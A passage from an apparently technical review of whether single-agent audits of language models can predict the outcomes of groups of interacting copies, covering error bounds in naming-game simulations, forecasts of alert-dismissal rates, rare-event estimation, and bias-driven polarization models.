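For GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African", D is about 0.2. For QwQ's choice between "Black" and "White", the strong word won every simulated run only when there were about 10,000 agents or more, which suggests a D of about 0.031 if the same curve applies. The table shows the range for both pairs if δ is 0.05, which is equivalent to a 2.5-point error in first choices.

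| Agents | GPT-4o, White/African | QwQ, Black/White |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.27 to 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 to 1.00 |

As the group grows, the range for GPT-4o narrows until the outcome is certain, while the range for QwQ widens until it rules out almost nothing. So large groups are the easiest to predict when the error is smaller than the distance to the boundary, and the hardest when it is larger.

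#### Finding the size of the error

One method gives guaranteed limits. The tester simulates the group once with every probability of saying A at the top of its error bar, and once with every probability at the bottom. The true chance that A wins lies between the two results if three conditions hold:

- All the true probabilities lie within their error bars.
- The groups always reach agreement.
- Changing a B to an A in a copy's memory never makes the copy less likely to say A.

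Llama 3.1 violates the last condition, which seems easy to meet in a game that rewards matching. A copy that played Q against M and then M against Q picks M next 55% of the time. A copy that played M against M and then M against Q has one more M in its memory, yet it picks M only 16% of the time. For such a model, the tester can draw many policies at random from within the error bars and simulate each one, which gives a likely range but no guarantee.

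Random errors in different states partly cancel, but errors with a common cause, such as compressing the model or slightly changing the prompt, may all favour the same word. The tester should therefore also shift every probability in the same direction and see whether the winner changes.

Flint and colleagues checked their stored probabilities against generated answers, and four of 64 differed significantly. If all 64 had been wrong by two points, about 15 or more should have differed, so a general error of that size is unlikely. The check is much weaker evidence against a two-point error in a few states, because a test on one near-even state would miss it about three times in four.

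If the provider hides the probabilities, estimating them to within one percentage point in every state takes about 9,600 answers per state, or 13 million in total. At the 95% level, about 68 of the 1,365 intervals would still miss the true value. For 95% confidence that all of them contain the true value, the intervals must be about twice as wide.

Results can also change between tests for reasons other than sampling error. In Wu and Xiao's tests, the share of agents that gave to a partner they knew nothing about rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model name stayed the same, so an error bar from the first day would have been useless by the second test. Wu and Xiao predict a total effect only when they know all the active pathways and have stable measurements of each. Otherwise they report the total as unidentified.

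#### Forecasting an average

Magistrali and Shani's groups did not have to settle on one answer, so they forecast the average rate of dismissal. They first recorded how often copies dismissed an alert after seeing d of their last five partners dismiss it, and called this g(d). If the copies dismiss at an average rate m, and the five remembered choices are independent, the forecast is the value of m that reproduces itself:

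m = Σ C(5, d) × m^d × (1 − m)^(5 − d) × g(d)

where C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d rounds out of five. There is only one such value, and the group returns to it after a disturbance, if five times the largest step between neighbouring values of g is below 1. The measured figure was 0.904. One more remembered dismissal therefore raised the chance of dismissing by at most 18 percentage points, and the guarantee holds up to 20.

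The error interval for 0.904 includes 1, so the data do not establish the guarantee. Because 0.904 is so close to 1, an error of one point in g could also move the forecast by up to 1/(1 − 0.904), or about ten points. The forecasts were much more accurate than this when the researchers added agents that always dismissed. They were within one point of the measured averages at all three numbers of such agents held out for testing.

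### Rare exceptions

In Flint and colleagues' equations, full agreement on a word lasts only if a copy with nothing but that word in its memory always says it. No finite number of trials can prove that it always will. If n trials produce no exceptions, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper 95% confidence limit.

After 1,000 trials without an exception, the rate could therefore be 0.3%. A group of 1,000 copies makes 2,000 choices per population round, so it could still produce six exceptions per round. If the agreement is stable, these exceptions usually die out. But when Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups of Llama 3.1 in full agreement on Q, the groups switched to M on their own, and exceptions like these could have started the switch.

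The 3/n limit also applies to events that become rarer as a group grows. In one of Wu and Xiao's simulations, gossip led to ten sanctions in a group of 8 agents but reached none of 945 decisions in a group of 64. The true rate in the larger group could have been as high as 0.3%.

For much rarer events, simple counting is impractical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method splits the path to a rare output into stages, estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiplies these chances.

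Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests instead. They look for the prompts most likely to produce an unwanted behaviour:

1. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model shows the behaviour, even if p is tiny.
2. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
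4. They extend the line to the share they care about, such as one prompt in 90,000.

For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts made from 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 prompts. Across all settings for the riskiest single prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. The forecasts can change noticeably with the choice of test prompts because they rely on only ten scores.

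The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar forecast and meets this assumption by randomly dividing 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests into a test set and a deployment set. In a group of interacting copies, the prompts change as the copies play, so a test with empty memories breaks the assumption. Testing with memory records from pilot groups would come closer to meeting it, but a larger group may produce states that are rare or absent in the pilots. Such a forecast would also estimate the chance of an exception but not the chance that other copies follow it.

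### Can single-agent tests determine the collective state?

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits of single agents cannot determine what state a population will end up in. It bases this on simulations, typically of 100 agents discussing a list of yes-or-no issues. At each step, one agent states its opinion on an issue, and another updates its own opinion and its trust in the speaker.

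Each agent belongs to class A or class B, which has nothing to do with the issues. A biased agent perceives a message from its own class as closer to its own opinion by an amount b, and a message from the other class as further away by the same amount. A negative b does the reverse. The researchers varied b and the fraction of biased agents, and found four collective states:

| Bias b | Biased agents | Result |
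|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Any fraction | Two opposed camps, unrelated to class |
| Positive | Nearly all | Two camps that follow class in both trust and opinion |
| Positive | Mixed with unbiased agents | Trust follows class, but opinion does not |
| Negative | Many | Agents distrust their own class, and no consistent camps form |

An audit of one agent can measure b, but Caticha and colleagues point out that the outcome also depends on the number of biased agents and the list of issues, which the audit doesn't measure.

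Much of this uncertainty disappears for identical models with the same instructions, because either all the agents have the bias or none do. The fraction of biased agents is therefore 1 or 0. According to the researchers' explanation, the state in which only trust follows class requires unbiased agents, so it should not occur. A developer will often know the issues too. In the simulations, increasing the number of issues from 5 to 100 moved the boundaries between the states but did not change their arrangement. Within this model, measuring b would therefore be enough to predict the kind of state, unless b is near a boundary.

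An audit that measured only b would miss other biases, including one that can decide whether the population reaches consensus. Caticha and colleagues also describe biases that depend only on the listener's class or only on the speaker's, and one that applies to every message. With this last bias, the population reaches consensus if every agent perceives all messages as closer to its own opinion, and distrust spreads if every agent perceives them as further away.

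It is also unclear how well the model describes copies of a language model. The simulated agents start with random opinions and levels of trust, whereas copies with the same prompt would start with nearly the same opinions. The researchers tested the update rule on GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent at a time. Its opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 cases, and its trust did so in 86.0% of 712 cases. They did not test whether groups of language models reach the four states.

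The evidence from naming games counts more directly against a general version of the claim. Flint and colleagues simulated groups using only responses measured one copy at a time, and the simulations closely matched live groups. A single-agent audit can therefore predict the odds for identical copies if the tester knows how the copies will meet and the audit covers every state, since first choices alone are not enough.

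A complete audit is much harder when agents exchange free text, because nobody can list every possible memory. In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, letting copies see one another's one-sentence reasons almost removed the gap between the two similar alerts. A forecast based on response probabilities measured without reasons would have been wrong.

*Physics of Agents* (2026) takes a middle course by fitting a simple model of social pressure to the behaviour of interacting agents and using it to predict how groups will answer new questions. The predictions clearly beat standard baselines and also held for new kinds of network. But they start from the agents' observed opinions and rely on data from groups, so they do not show that testing agents in isolation would be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole system in a sandbox over many rounds,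 because some failures take time to develop. This is the safer choice when the agents differ or use tools that a table of responses leaves out.

When chance decides the outcome, even a complete audit can give only the probability of each result. In Caticha and colleagues' unbiased populations, random initial differences determine which camp each agent joins. In a perfectly symmetric naming game, no test of the model's copies can predict which name the next group will choose.
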